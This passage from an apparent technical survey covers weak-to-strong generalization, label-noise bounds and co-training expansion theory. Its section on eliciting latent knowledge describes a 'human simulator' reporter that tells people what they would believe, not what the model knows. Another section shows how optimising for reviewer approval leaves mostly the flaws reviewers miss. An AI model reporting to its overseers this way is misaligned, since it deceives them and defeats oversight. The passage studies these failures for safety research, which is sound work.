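This bound has the same form as the guarantee under independence, but its denominator uses the worst error rate instead of the average. For α = 0.30 and a weak error of 0.32, the bound is 10% if β is 0.40, but it rises to 100%, which makes it useless, if β is 0.49.

Bounded noise is a far more plausible assumption than independence, because it allows the supervisor to do worse on hard examples than on easy ones. But it has to hold for every kind of example, including rare ones. A supervisor that is 98% accurate overall violates it if it is usually wrong about a particular kind of example that makes up 1% of cases. Biased training data can produce such a supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a supervisor that learns from data in which one group is a minority, then labels new data in which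 that group's share may differ. If the supervisor relies on a cue that works only for the majority, its mistakes will cluster in the minority.

The student's view doesn't have to be sufficient if the chance of a mistake depends only on v and is the same for positives and negatives at that point. Let p be the probability that an example with view v is truly positive. The supervisor then calls it positive with probability p(1 − α(v)) + (1 − p)α(v), and

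P(weak label positive) − ½ = (1 − 2α(v)) × (p − ½)

If α(v) is below one half, both sides have the same sign, so the more probable weak label is also the more probable true label. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under such noise, any method that converges to the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges to the best one for the true labels. The code reviewer doesn't meet this condition because its error rate was much higher on unsafe programs than on safe ones. The paper also shows that under a broad range of noise that depends on the class as well, the noisy labels still rank examples correctly, so only the threshold may be wrong.

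Without an assumption that limits where the supervisor's mistakes fall, no training method can guarantee a large improvement. Suppose the region holds 36% of all examples, and the supervisor labels 55% of those positive. If they are all actually positive, the supervisor is wrong on 45% of them, and its overall error rate is 16.2%. If they are all negative, it is wrong on 55% of them, and its overall error rate is 19.8%. The weak labels are the same in both cases, so any method produces the same student. Each of the student's answers in the region is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its overall error rates in the two cases add up to at least 36%, and one of them must be at least 18%.

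Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without correct labels or strong assumptions, the worst-case error of every method is at least proportional to the average noise rate. They also show that simply fitting the noisy labels achieves the best possible guarantee of this form, so a cleverer training method can't replace the missing assumption.

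### A student that predicts the supervisor

The extreme case of shared mistakes is a student that has learned to predict what the supervisor would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes this case. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, a prediction model, forecasts what will happen after a sequence of actions and what the camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using training answers from people who have watched the video.

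Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* answers from what the prediction model has inferred about the room. A *human simulator* answers as a person who saw the video would. They agree as long as people can tell what happened. If a thief replaces the diamond and makes the camera show an intact vault, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is safe.

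Christiano and his co-authors argue that training on human answers favours the simulator if people make any systematic mistake, because the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't. In the terms used above, the simulator has a weak error of zero and the translator has a weak error of α, which doesn't need to be large for the argument to hold. With perfect labels, both reporters would fit the training data equally well, and the tendencies of the training process would determine which one it produced.

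A simulator may be harder to learn than a translator that reports the truth, because the simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons from the video to an answer. The translator only needs to find the relevant facts in what the prediction model already represents. A developer could increase the translator's advantage by adding a penalty for complexity or computing time to the training objective.

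We can work out how large the advantage has to be. Suppose training minimises weak error plus λ times the cost of a function. The truth beats the simulator only if

λ × (cost of simulator − cost of truth) > α

Raising λ is not enough, because a heavy penalty also favours functions that are too simple. If the two classes are equally common, a student that always gives the same answer has a weak error of ½ and almost no complexity. The truth beats this student only if λ × (complexity of the truth) is below ½ − α. It can beat both this student and the simulator only if the simulator is more than 1/(1 − 2α) times as complex as the truth. This threshold is about 1.02 at α = 0.01 and 2.5 at α = 0.30.

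Christiano and colleagues doubt that translating a prediction model's knowledge truthfully will always be simpler than simulating a person. The complexity of simulating a person depends on how complicated people are, so it stays the same as AI systems grow. Translation may become more complex, because a larger model may represent the world in terms further from human ones. If it represents the world as atoms, even counting the people in a room takes a complicated function. The prediction model may also already contain a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse with little added complexity.

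They are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time. A simulator has to reason through the human's whole picture of the situation for each question, while a translator can reuse reasoning that the prediction model has already done. But the penalty helps only if the training questions are hard enough to make simulation slow. They found no dataset that guarantees this, but did not rule one out.

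They regard label errors as the more tractable part of the problem, but they assume very low error rates. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, they think an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. To reach that rate, they suggest penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. Weak supervisors that mislabel 10% or 30% of examples far exceed this rate, so weak-to-strong training has to rely much more on the supervisor being hard to simulate.

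There is some evidence that today's models have difficulty imitating their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with these errors than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity and were trained without early stopping. When there are only two labels, this partly restates that larger students are more accurate, since agreeing with a wrong label is a mistake. Their initial experiments with different kinds of supervisor error are more informative, because they showed that students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. But these were the errors of small language models, and human errors may be much easier to predict.

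### Selecting outputs for approval

The discussion so far has assumed that the supervisor's mistakes stay in the same places, but they can move if a developer uses the supervisor's approval to decide which outputs to keep or reinforce. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research under human review, optimising for approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly those they are least likely to catch.

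A numerical example shows the effect on α. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of research, of which 800 are sound, 150 have an obvious flaw and 50 have a subtle one. The reviewer rejects 90% of the work with obvious flaws, 10% of the work with subtle flaws and 10% of the sound work.

| | Before review | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 720 | 648 |
| Obvious flaw | 150 | 15 | 1.5 |
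| Subtle flaw | 50 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Share that is flawed | 20% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Flawed work the reviewer would miss next time | 30% | 70% | 87% |

The review reduces the flawed share of the research from 20% to 7.7%. But the reviewer, although as careful as before, is wrong about 70% of the remaining flawed work, compared with 30% of the flawed work before the review. A student that can recognise flawed work but can't distinguish the two kinds of flaw would have learned from the original labels to reject flawed work, but it will learn to accept it if trained by plain fitting on the labels for the approved work.

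Changing the threshold or class weights, which rescued the code reviewer's student, could still help this student, but not one that distinguishes subtle flaws from obvious ones. The reviewer rejects subtly flawed work exactly as often as sound work, so the labels contain no information for telling them apart.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure its size. The effect depends on reviewers catching some flaws much more reliably than others. If the reviewer caught 70% of both kinds, selection would leave the mix of flaws unchanged, and the miss rate would stay at 30%. They also claim that current AI systems already make many errors on complex research, but concede that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch.

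Using an AI system as the reviewer may not solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that systems with shared weights, training data or training methods are likely to make correlated errors, and that human reviewers also share biases. A larger panel helps only if its members miss different things. Li and Cai show that disagreements among several supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not the error they all share. If every reviewer approves the same 45 subtly flawed pieces of research, comparing their verdicts will show no disagreement about any of them.

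## Expansion between two views and repeated co-training

So far, one student has learned from one supervisor, which labelled the data once. In co-training, the two label examples for each other over many rounds. Later rounds can reach examples that the first could not, so co-training can tolerate much more dependence between the two views. Theorists have weakened the independence assumption twice, first to *weak dependence* and then to *expansion*. Under weak dependence, a single round can still reach nearly every example, while under expansion it may take many rounds.

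### Weak dependence

Researchers use the name for several different conditions and trace them all to Abney's *Bootstrapping* (2002). Abney's own condition, weak rule dependence, concerns two particular rules, one for each view. Given the true label, one rule's answer may still help predict the other's, but only up to a limit. With two labels, this amounts to a limit on the error covariance κ. Such a limit is useful because, by the earlier identity, the rules' disagreement rate is an upper bound on the supervisor's error if 2κ is at most (1 − 2α) × true error. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) objects that Abney defines weak dependence only theoretically and doesn't explain intuitively what it means in practice.

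Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, state a condition on the complete views instead. Let S₁ be any set of values of x1, and S₂ any set of values of x2. Among positive examples, there must be some λ above zero such that

Pr(x2 in S₂ | x1 in S₁) ≥ λ × Pr(x2 in S₂)

for every choice of the two sets. Suppose 40% of course home pages have a link that contains "homework". Under independence, the figure is also 40% among course pages that contain "handouts". Weak dependence with λ = 0.2 only requires it to be at least 8%. But the condition does rule out combinations that never occur. If German course pages never have English links, no positive λ will do.

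*Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes weak dependence as a mixture. Given the true label, the two views are drawn independently with probability λ, and with probability 1 − λ they can be correlated in any way. If the independent draws follow each view's usual distribution, this is the same inequality as Balcan and colleagues', except that it must hold for negatives as well as positives.

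One round of labelling can be enough under this condition. Suppose the supervisor is confident about a small set of positives and is right about all of them. The student trains on these until it misses only 1% of them. By the inequality, it then misses at most 1%/λ of *all* positives, which is 5% when λ = 0.2. The size of the supervisor's set doesn't matter, as long as it supplies enough training examples.

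This argument fails if some of the supervisor's labels are wrong, and so does Blum and Mitchell's algorithm for *halfspaces*. A halfspace is a classifier that adds up weighted features and answers "positive" if the total passes a threshold. Blum and Mitchell's method needs the wrong labels to look like random noise, with the same rate α for every value of x2 in a true class. Under the mixture, the rate for a particular value v is

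α(v) = λα + (1 − λ) × r(v)

where r(v) is the rate of wrong labels in the correlated part. Take α = 0.30 and λ = 0.5. If the correlated part always pairs some value of x2 with pages that the supervisor mislabels, 65% of the labels for that value are wrong. A student that follows the majority then gets every such example wrong. In fact r(v) only has to exceed 70% to turn the majority. Since r(v) averages 30%, this can happen for up to 30/70, or nearly 43%, of the examples in the class, so the student can be worse than its supervisor.

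To rule this out for any kind of correlation, λ has to exceed 1/(2(1 − α)). This threshold is 0.71 for a supervisor with a 30% error rate and still slightly above 0.5 for one with a 1% error rate. Diakonikolas and colleagues remark that λ is usually taken to be very small.

The data still contain enough information to find the correct classifier. Diakonikolas and colleagues use Blum and Mansour's result that if two predictors, one on each view, disagree on less than a fraction t of examples, then to within an error of 4t/λ they must match the truth, its reverse, or one of the two constant answers. With λ = 0.5 and 0.5% disagreement, this error bound is 4%. A learner could look for a pair that rarely disagrees and gives each answer reasonably often, then use a few correct labels to tell the truth from its reverse. But for halfspaces this search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly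 in every case.

*Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators under Weak Dependence* (2017) gives the first fast algorithm for learning halfspaces under weak dependence, using a single correct label. The data must be centred on the origin and lie some distance from the boundary. Diakonikolas and colleagues drop the centring requirement by letting the learner ask for correct labels. When the two predictors disagree, at least one is wrong, so the learner asks for the true label and updates the one that made the mistake. If the data lie some distance from the boundary, the number of labels requested doesn't grow with the accuracy required. They report that nobody knows whether a fast algorithm exists without label requests or extra conditions on the data.

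Both methods revise the predictors on *both* views. They therefore don't carry over to ordinary weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor stays fixed.

### Expansion as a graph

Balcan and colleagues' main condition allows many combinations of views never to occur. Let S₁ and S₂ now be the sets of values on which the two predictors are *confident*, meaning that they call an example positive. Outside these sets they have no opinion. The positive examples are *ε-expanding* if, for every possible pair of such sets,

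Pr(exactly one confident) ≥ ε × min[Pr(both confident), Pr(neither confident)]

We can picture this as a graph with a dot on the left for each value of x1, a dot on the right for each value of x2, and a line for each positive example, joining its two views. One predictor can give the other a new label only on a line with exactly one confident end. If both ends are confident, the predictors learn nothing new from the example, and if neither end is, they cannot label it. Expansion requires enough lines with exactly one confident end, however far the confident sets have spread. If German course pages have only German links, and English ones only English links, predictors that start from English pages run out of such lines before they reach any German page.

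Something like expansion is therefore necessary. Balcan and colleagues note that their definition is slightly stronger than it needs to be, because it covers every pair of sets, and a few pairs that fail to expand would do no harm if co-training was unlikely to reach them. They also give a version that covers only sets the learners could produce.

To compare expansion with the stronger conditions, they introduce *left-right expansion*. If S₁ holds at most half of the positives, and S₂ covers at least 1 − ε of those in S₁, then S₂ must be at least 1 + ε times as large as S₁. The same must hold with the views exchanged. Lang and colleagues describe their condition as similar, but it doesn't need two views and allows for wrong labels.

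Suppose the supervisor is confident about 10% of positives, the student learns to recognise 95% of these, and neither is ever wrong when confident. The table shows how many of *all* positives the student must recognise.

| Condition on the views | Positives the student recognises |
|---|---|
| Independence | at least 95% |
| Weak dependence with λ = 0.2 | at least 75% |
| Left-right expansion with ε = 0.05 | at least 10.5% |

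Left-right expansion guarantees only a small gain, but co-training can repeat that gain. Balcan and colleagues prove that left-right expansion implies ordinary expansion with the slightly smaller constant ε/(1 + ε). The converse doesn't always hold.

They give two examples of data that expand without satisfying weak dependence. In one, each view is a list of d numbers, and an example is positive if every number lies within a set range. These ranges form a rectangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. For a random positive example, x2 is a copy of x1 with one randomly chosen number redrawn from its range. Weak dependence fails because, when d is at least 2, x2 can never have every number in the upper half of its range if x1 has every number in the lower half. The data still expand because a series of examples, each changing one number, can connect any two points in the rectangle.

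The expansion constant is of order 1/d. For example, suppose d is 20 and both predictors are confident wherever the first number is in the lower half of its range. The first number falls in different halves in the two views only if it is the one redrawn (probability 1/20) and its new value lands in the other half (probability 1/2). So exactly one predictor is confident on 2.5% of positives, both are on 48.75%, and neither is on 48.75%. The ratio of 2.5% to 48.75% is about 0.05, so ε can't be larger than that.

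In the other example, the data in each view fall into clusters of equal size, and every cluster is either entirely positive or entirely negative. Each positive cluster in one view occurs with only three positive clusters in the other, whereas under independence it would occur equally often with all of them. The learner assumes that everything in a cluster has the same label, so one labelled example labels its whole cluster. The label then passes to three clusters in the other view, from there to the clusters linked with those, and so on. With 5,000 positive clusters in each view, one round from a single cluster would reach 0.06% of the positive clusters in the other view. Repeated rounds will reach all of them if the links form an *expander graph*, in which every group of clusters has many links to clusters outside it. A graph with three randomly chosen links per cluster very probably has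 this property.

### Co-training round by round

Balcan and colleagues' version of co-training starts with two confident sets that together cover some share ρ of the positives. Each round has three steps:

1. Collect the unlabelled examples on which at least one predictor is confident.
2. Treat all of them as positive, and train a new predictor on each view.
3. Replace the old confident sets with those of the new predictors.

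After the last round, the algorithm calls an example positive if either predictor is confident about it, and negative otherwise.

The proof follows the share p of positives on which both predictors are confident. While p is no larger than the share on which neither is confident, expansion makes the group with at least one confident predictor at least (1 + ε)p. The new predictors train on this whole group. If each misses at most ε/8 of it, both are confident on at least

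(1 − ε/4)(1 + ε)p ≥ (1 + ε/2)p

With ε = 0.1, coverage grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per round. Starting from 1%, it reaches 2.7% after 20 rounds, 7% after 40 and 19% after 60. It reaches half after about 80 rounds, since 1.05⁸⁰ is about 50. These are guaranteed minimums, and coverage may grow faster on real data.

Progress then slows, because the examples that remain limit how much the predictors can gain. If u is the share of positives that the two predictors don't yet both cover, the guaranteed growth factor falls to 1 + uε/8. At that rate, going from half to 99% takes roughly another 370 rounds. For a final error of ε_final, the theorem gives the total number of rounds as at most a constant times

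(1/ε) × log(1/ε_final) + 1/(ερ)

The second term looks larger than necessary. Exponential growth from a share ρ takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ρ)/ε, which is about 46 in this example, while 1/(ερ) is 1,000.

The guarantee also requires very accurate learners. In every round, each predictor may miss at most a fraction ε × ε_final/8 of the examples it trains on. With ε = 0.1 and a final error of 1%, that is one example in 8,000.

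A more serious restriction is that neither predictor may ever be confident and wrong. Balcan and colleagues ensure this by assuming that each learner can learn from positive examples alone without ever labeling a negative example positive. Some simple classes allow this. A rectangle learner, for example, can output the smallest rectangle that encloses the positive examples seen so far, which always lies inside the true one. Under this assumption the negatives don't need to expand, which helps when the positives are documents on one topic and the negatives are everything else. Fewer hypothesis classes permit predictors that are reliably right about both positives and negatives.

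Few weak supervisors meet this requirement. The theorem allows a supervisor to leave 99% of positives unlabelled, but not to mislabel any example. In Lang and colleagues' terms, it guarantees coverage expansion but not pseudolabel correction. It would apply to a code reviewer who flags only a few programs, all of them unsafe, but not to one who wrongly flags 10% of safe programs.

### How mistakes spread

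Balcan and colleagues also analyse, though only heuristically, what happens when some labels are wrong. They suppose that the two views belong to different classes in a fraction η of examples, so the same fraction of links in the graph connects the two classes. Let *coverage* be the share of positives that the predictors are confident about, *false coverage* the share of negatives that they wrongly call positive, and *purity* the share of their confident answers that are correct. False coverage starts at zero, but once a few wrong links cause some negatives to be labelled positive, the label spreads from these to other negatives just as it spreads among positives.

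While coverage and false coverage are both small, each doubles in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. During each doubling, false coverage also gains η × coverage from the wrong links, so after k doublings it is about kη/2 times coverage. Purity therefore falls slowly at first. Later, coverage levels off as it approaches 100%, but false coverage is still far from its limit and keeps doubling.

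The table applies this rule to predictors that start with 1% coverage and no false coverage. The figures are rough because they treat all growth as doubling.

| Noise η | False coverage when coverage reaches 64% | Further doublings until false coverage reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.19% | 8.0 |

A tenfold cut in noise delays the collapse by only about 3.3 doublings. If the process runs long enough, the predictors label every example positive, which gives 50% accuracy when the two classes are equally common.

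Balcan and colleagues simulated this on the cluster example, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view. Each cluster had three links, and each link led to the wrong class with probability 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. At all three noise levels, coverage of the positives grew exponentially, and accuracy on the negatives fell exponentially after a delay. Overall accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. The runs lasted only about 8 to 14 rounds because a random graph with three links per cluster expands much faster than the guaranteed minimum for ε = 0.1.

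In their calculation for equal classes, the peak comes when coverage and false coverage add up to 1, which is when the predictors call half of all examples positive. A developer who knew how common each class was could therefore stop at about the right time without any correct labels. But this relies on both classes spreading at the same rate, and the developer couldn't tell from the labels if they didn't.

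The same thing could happen in a chain of models in which each labels data for the next. Such a chain is meant to extend human oversight to tasks that people can't judge, with each model handling slightly harder cases than the one before. If each model's mistakes become training data for the next, they can spread along with its correct answers. Several generations of improvement would then be weak evidence that the next will also improve, since accuracy in the simulations kept rising until shortly before the decline. Fresh correct labels at each stage would help by keeping mistakes from being passed on unnoticed.

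The simulation is pessimistic in one way, because a single wrong link is enough to mislabel a whole cluster. When a student receives many labels for similar examples, the correct labels can outweigh a few wrong ones. We could model this by requiring two confident neighbours before a cluster gets a label. Fewer mistakes would get through, but labels would spread much more slowly or stop, because a cluster at the edge of the covered region usually has only one confident neighbour.

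### Disagreement and connection

*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) analyses co-training without assuming that confident answers are correct. In this analysis, two classifiers label randomly chosen examples for each other. One can teach the other only where they disagree, but some of these disagreements are the teacher's mistakes. Wang and Zhou therefore measure the useful information as the disagreement rate minus the teacher's error rate. For their theorem to guarantee that both classifiers improve in the first round, the initial disagreement rate must exceed each classifier's error rate plus half of the other's.

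If both classifiers are wrong on 20% of examples, the theorem requires them to disagree on more than 30%. Independent errors would produce 32% disagreement, so the theorem allows an error covariance of just under 0.01. If both are wrong on 25% or more, even independent errors don't produce enough disagreement, although Blum and Mitchell's theorem still applies. This analysis therefore needs more accurate classifiers, but it allows their disagreement to come from more sources. For example, it covers two different learning algorithms that see the same features, as supervisor and student usually do.

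Wang and Zhou also explain why co-training stops helping. As the classifiers train on each other's labels, they grow more alike and eventually settle on fixed answers, which may be wrong because each classifier's training data include the other's mistakes. Once the two nearly always agree, each is in effect training on its own answers, and further rounds can make both worse. Wang and Zhou ran co-training on Blum and Mitchell's web pages, averaging over 100 runs. When they started with only 3 positive and 9 negative labels, disagreement rose for a few rounds, as each classifier learned more from its own view, and then fell. Across their experiments, error rates levelled off when disagreement did.

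In their other main result, they link two examples if a classifier on either view would carry a label from one to the other. When linked examples always have the same true label, co-training labels everything correctly if and only if each unlabelled example has a path of links to a labelled one. The path may switch between views.

This condition is weaker than expansion. If 1,000 clusters form a single long chain, a label at one end eventually reaches the other, although ε is tiny because a cut in the middle crosses only one link. Expansion mainly determines how fast labels spread. The path condition also allows separate groups, provided each contains a labelled example, so one labelled German course page would be enough for the German pages.

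Wang and Zhou present their condition as more general than all the earlier ones, but their treatment of weak dependence has a gap. They set an *upper* limit on how often two clusters occur together, relative to chance, whereas Balcan and colleagues and Diakonikolas and colleagues set a *lower* limit. An upper limit doesn't guarantee that the clusters are connected. Suppose the positives form two equal clusters in each view, and each cluster occurs only with its counterpart in the other view. Each pair then occurs twice as often as it would by chance, which satisfies an upper limit of 2, but labels can't spread from one pair to the other.

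Wang and Zhou also consider views that aren't sufficient. If at least one view labels each example confidently, they bound the final error by the average error of the best classifiers on the two views plus half the rate at which those classifiers disagree. If each classifier is wrong on 10% of examples and they disagree on 6%, the bound is 13%, so it doesn't guarantee that co-training does better than the best classifier on one view.

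When links can join examples with different labels, Wang and Zhou also require that correct labels outweigh wrong ones whenever labels reach a new group of linked examples. If they do so by some margin, and at least 99% of each group has the same true label, the final accuracy is at least 99%, however many rounds it takes. This extends the requirement that the supervisor's majority answer be right to every group and every round. A developer can check from unlabelled data whether the paths exist, but needs true labels to check the majorities.

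## Expansion among similar inputs, without two views

A language model that reads the same text as its supervisor has no separate view, so the co-training theorems don't apply to it directly. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for a second view by linking whole examples instead of views, and Lang and colleagues adapted the idea to weak supervision. A line in the graph now joins two similar examples, such as a film review and a paraphrase of it, rather than the two views of one web page, as in co-training. The review and its paraphrase could be called two views, as Wei and colleagues remark, but they are far too strongly correlated to be conditionally independent. Both papers also allow the supervisor to be wrong, whereas Balcan and colleagues had to assume that confident answers are always right.

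### Neighbours, stability and expansion

The *neighbourhood* of an example x is the set of examples that count as similar to it. Lang and colleagues allow any symmetric definition of similarity. For instance, the neighbours of a text could be its fluent paraphrases, or all texts to which a pretrained model gives nearly the same internal representation. A student is *stable* at x (both papers say "robust") if it gives x and all its neighbours the same label.

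Within one true class, S_good contains the examples that the supervisor labelled correctly, S_bad those it labelled wrongly, and T those it left unlabelled. S is the union of S_good and S_bad, so α is the share of S that lies in S_bad.

Expansion measures how thoroughly two of these groups mix. For groups A and B, *(c, q)-expansion* requires that

share of A with a neighbour in U > c × share of B that lies in U

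for every relevant set U that makes up more than a fraction q of B. For example, let A be S_good, let B be S_bad, and let c be 0.8. If U contains 10% of the mislabelled reviews, then more than 8% of the correctly labelled reviews must have a neighbour in U. The number q exempts small sets, which may happen to have few neighbours.

Expansion only has to hold for sets that the student's hypothesis class F can produce. Each function in F defines two sets within B: the examples on which it is stable and wrong, and those on which it is stable and right. Some groups of reviews will always lack neighbours, but this does no harm unless a function in F produces one of those groups. Expansion therefore depends on the data, the supervisor, the chosen neighbourhoods and the student.

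### Why copying a mistake is costly

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 positive reviews. A perfect student disagrees with the weak label on those 200. A second student copies 50 of the mistakes and corrects the other 150.

1. By copying 50 mistakes, the second student avoids 50 disagreements.
2. If it is stable on those 50 reviews, it gives the same wrong answer to all their neighbours.
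3. Suppose 80 of the neighbours are positive reviews with correct labels. The student now disagrees with each of these labels.
4. Its disagreements add up to 150 + 80 = 230, so it fits the weak labels less well than the perfect student does.

In general, if S_bad expands to S_good, copying a share u of the mistakes reduces weak error by αu but adds at least c(1 − α)u. Copying therefore increases weak error overall whenever c is above α/(1 − α), which is 0.25 in this example. The supervisor is wrong on 50 of the 130 examples that the second student gets wrong, or 38%. A function fits the weak labels better than the true labels do only if this share exceeds one half, and expansion keeps it lower because wrongly labeled examples have correctly labeled neighbors.

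The argument fails if the student is unstable. The bag-of-words student can call "an incredible burden" positive and "a horrible burden" negative, so it copies the rule's mistake at no cost. In the published version of their paper, Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion needed for correcting mistakes fails if F contains an exact copy of the supervisor. The copy gives different labels to a correctly labelled review and its mislabelled neighbour, so it is unstable at both. The correctly labelled reviews where the copy is stable have no mislabelled neighbours, and therefore can't expand to S_bad. (If these reviews make up less than a fraction q of S_good, expansion exempts them, but the theorem then excludes the copy for being unstable too often.)

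A richer hypothesis class thus has two opposing effects. It may let the student fit the weak labels better, which lowers one term of the bound, but it may also contain functions closer to the supervisor, which lowers c. The theory doesn't imply that larger or smaller classes are better in general.

### Examples that carry no label

The simplest theorem in Lang and colleagues' paper bounds the student's error on T, the examples that the supervisor left unlabelled. Let w be the student's weak error on S, and let ν be the share of T on which the student is unstable. If T expands to S_good, then

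true error on T ≤ ν + max(q, w / (c(1 − α)))

To prove this, let U be the part of T on which the student is both wrong and stable. All its other mistakes on T are unstable, so its error is at most ν plus the share of T in U. If that share is at most q, the proof is finished. Otherwise U is large enough to expand, and more than c times that share of S_good has a neighbour in U. The student gives each of these neighbours the same wrong answer. Their weak labels are correct, so each one is a disagreement. Since S_good makes up 1 − α of S, it follows that

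w ≥ c(1 − α) × share of T in U

and dividing by c(1 − α) gives the bound.

With α = 0.20, c = 0.8, q = 0.05, w = 0.20 and a fully stable student, the bound is 0.20/0.64, or 31%. This is a poor bound, because a perfect student also has a weak error of 0.20 and gets the same 31%. The bound counts every disagreement with the supervisor as a sign of error, even when the student is correcting the supervisor.

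Their main coverage theorem removes this defect by assuming that T also expands to S_bad. If a stable student is wrong on a share u of T, it is right on the remaining 1 − u, and these right answers spread to mislabelled neighbours. There the student must disagree with the supervisor as well, so

w ≥ c(1 − α)u + cα(1 − u)

Solving for u and allowing for instability gives

true error on T ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) × ν + max(q, (w − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)))

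With the same numbers, the bound is 0.04/0.48, or about 8%. The theorem requires w + ν to be below c(1 − q − α), which rules out a student that is wrong on nearly all of T. Such a student's few right answers would form a set too small to expand.

### Examples with wrong labels

For S itself, the proof starts from the student's right answers. Let V be the part of S_good on which the student is right and stable. If S_good expands to S_bad and V is larger than a fraction q of S_good, then

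share of S_bad that the student gets right ≥ c × share of S_good in V

With c = 0.8, a student that is right and stable on 95% of the correctly labelled examples must correct at least 76% of the supervisor's mistakes. In terms of error rates, the theorem is

true error on S ≤ w + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α/(1 − 2α)) × ν

where ν is now the unstable share of S. The theorem requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2α). The share of S on which the student either disagrees with the weak label or is unstable must be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. Without expansion, all we would have is the crude bound w + α.

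This form is simple but loose. Lang and colleagues derive it from a tighter bound,

true error on S ≤ (w − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αν) / (1 − 2c′α)

where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα). The constant c compares S_bad with S_good, while c′ compares S_bad with all of S. For α = 0.20, c = 0.8, w = 0.20 and a stable student, the simple bound is 16% and the tighter one 10%.

### Conditional independence as a special case

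Blum and Mitchell's guarantee follows from these theorems if we define two examples as neighbours when they have the same x2, the student's view. The student's output depends only on x2, so it gives all neighbours the same label and is stable everywhere.

Any set of its right or wrong answers then depends only on x2. Suppose the student is wrong on all positive pages whose links contain a certain word. Under conditional independence, such pages make up the same share of S_good, S_bad and T. Each share therefore equals the share with a neighbour in either of the other groups. This holds for every set, however small, so c = 1 and q = 0. The coverage theorem and the tighter correction bound both become

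true error ≤ (w − α) / (1 − 2α)

which is the formula from the independent case. The simple correction bound is looser: for α = 0.30 and w = 0.32 it gives 17% instead of 5%.

Weak dependence fits the same scheme. With these neighbourhoods and a supervisor that labels every input, Balcan and colleagues' condition implies that c′ is at least λ. The tighter bound then guarantees that a student with a weak error of α improves on the supervisor when λ exceeds 1/(2(1 − α)), the same threshold as before.

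### Stability on average

Under the definition used so far, a student is unstable at x if it gives even one of x's neighbours a different label. This is strict for text, because a long review has many possible paraphrases and the student will probably label an oddly worded one differently. Lang and colleagues therefore call a student *η-stable* at x if it gives a different label to at most a fraction η of x's neighbours.

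They can then start from an average, the probability γ that the student labels a random example and a random one of its neighbours differently. By Markov's inequality, the student fails to be η-stable on at most γ/η of the examples. If γ is 1% and η is 20%, that is at most 5%. This still allows every example to have some neighbours that the student labels differently from it.

In exchange, the theorems require *robust expansion*, a stronger form of expansion in which a set's neighbourhood must stay large after we remove whichever fraction η of the links shrinks it most. Suppose a set U has neighbours in 32% of S_good, but 90% of its links lead to only 2% of S_good. An η-stable student could ignore the other 10% of the links, so for η = 0.10 only the 2% counts.

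This relaxation helps less when few examples have labels. If only 6% of a review's paraphrases contain one of the supervisor's keywords, a student with η = 0.06 can give a different answer on exactly those paraphrases. Its mistakes on unlabelled reviews would then cause no disagreements. So η must be smaller than the share of neighbours that have labels. With η below 6%, γ must be below 0.3% for Markov's inequality to keep the unstable share under 5%.

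### The earlier condition of Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues study self-training, in which a new model learns from the predictions of an earlier one. They define neighbours through data augmentation, which makes small changes to an input, such as cropping an image, that shouldn't alter its label. Two inputs are neighbours if such changes can turn both into the same input.

Their expansion constant compares sizes within a whole class. If a set holds at most a fraction a of the class, its neighbourhood must be at least c times as large as the set itself, or cover the entire class. This c can be well above 1, unlike Lang and colleagues' constant, which compares shares of two groups. Their main theorem requires the supervisor to mislabel less than a third of each class, and c to be above 3 for sets up to that size. A student that minimises a weighted sum of its weak error and its instability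 then satisfies

true error ≤ (2/(c − 1)) × supervisor's error + (2c/(c − 1)) × μ

Here μ is the share of examples so close to another class that a small alteration changes the true label. The constant c in this bound can't exceed 1 divided by the supervisor's highest per-class error rate. If the supervisor's error rate is 15% in every class and c is 6, the bound is 6% plus 2.4μ.

Some simple distributions provably meet the condition. If each class is a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, then with a suitable radius, every set of up to 16% of the class has a neighbourhood six times its size. A weaker version holds if a smooth function maps the Gaussian onto a complicated surface, which is a common model of how natural images are distributed.

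With enough expansion, the weak labels are needed only to settle which class is which, much like the single correct label in co-training. In a second theorem, Wei and colleagues assume that sets of up to half a class expand by some factor above 1. A stable classifier that assigns every label often enough must then nearly match the true classes, though it may mix up their names. For a factor of 1.5, its error is at most 3μ after we correct the names.

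Expansion concerns all possible inputs and usually fails on a training set, where examples are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with BigGAN, an image generator. For typical misclassified images, they searched the generator's possible outputs and found correctly classified neighbours close by. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. The student therefore has to generalise across gaps in its training data, which a nearest-neighbour method couldn't do.

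Lang and colleagues compare this condition with their own and find it stricter in several ways:

- It requires worst-case stability.
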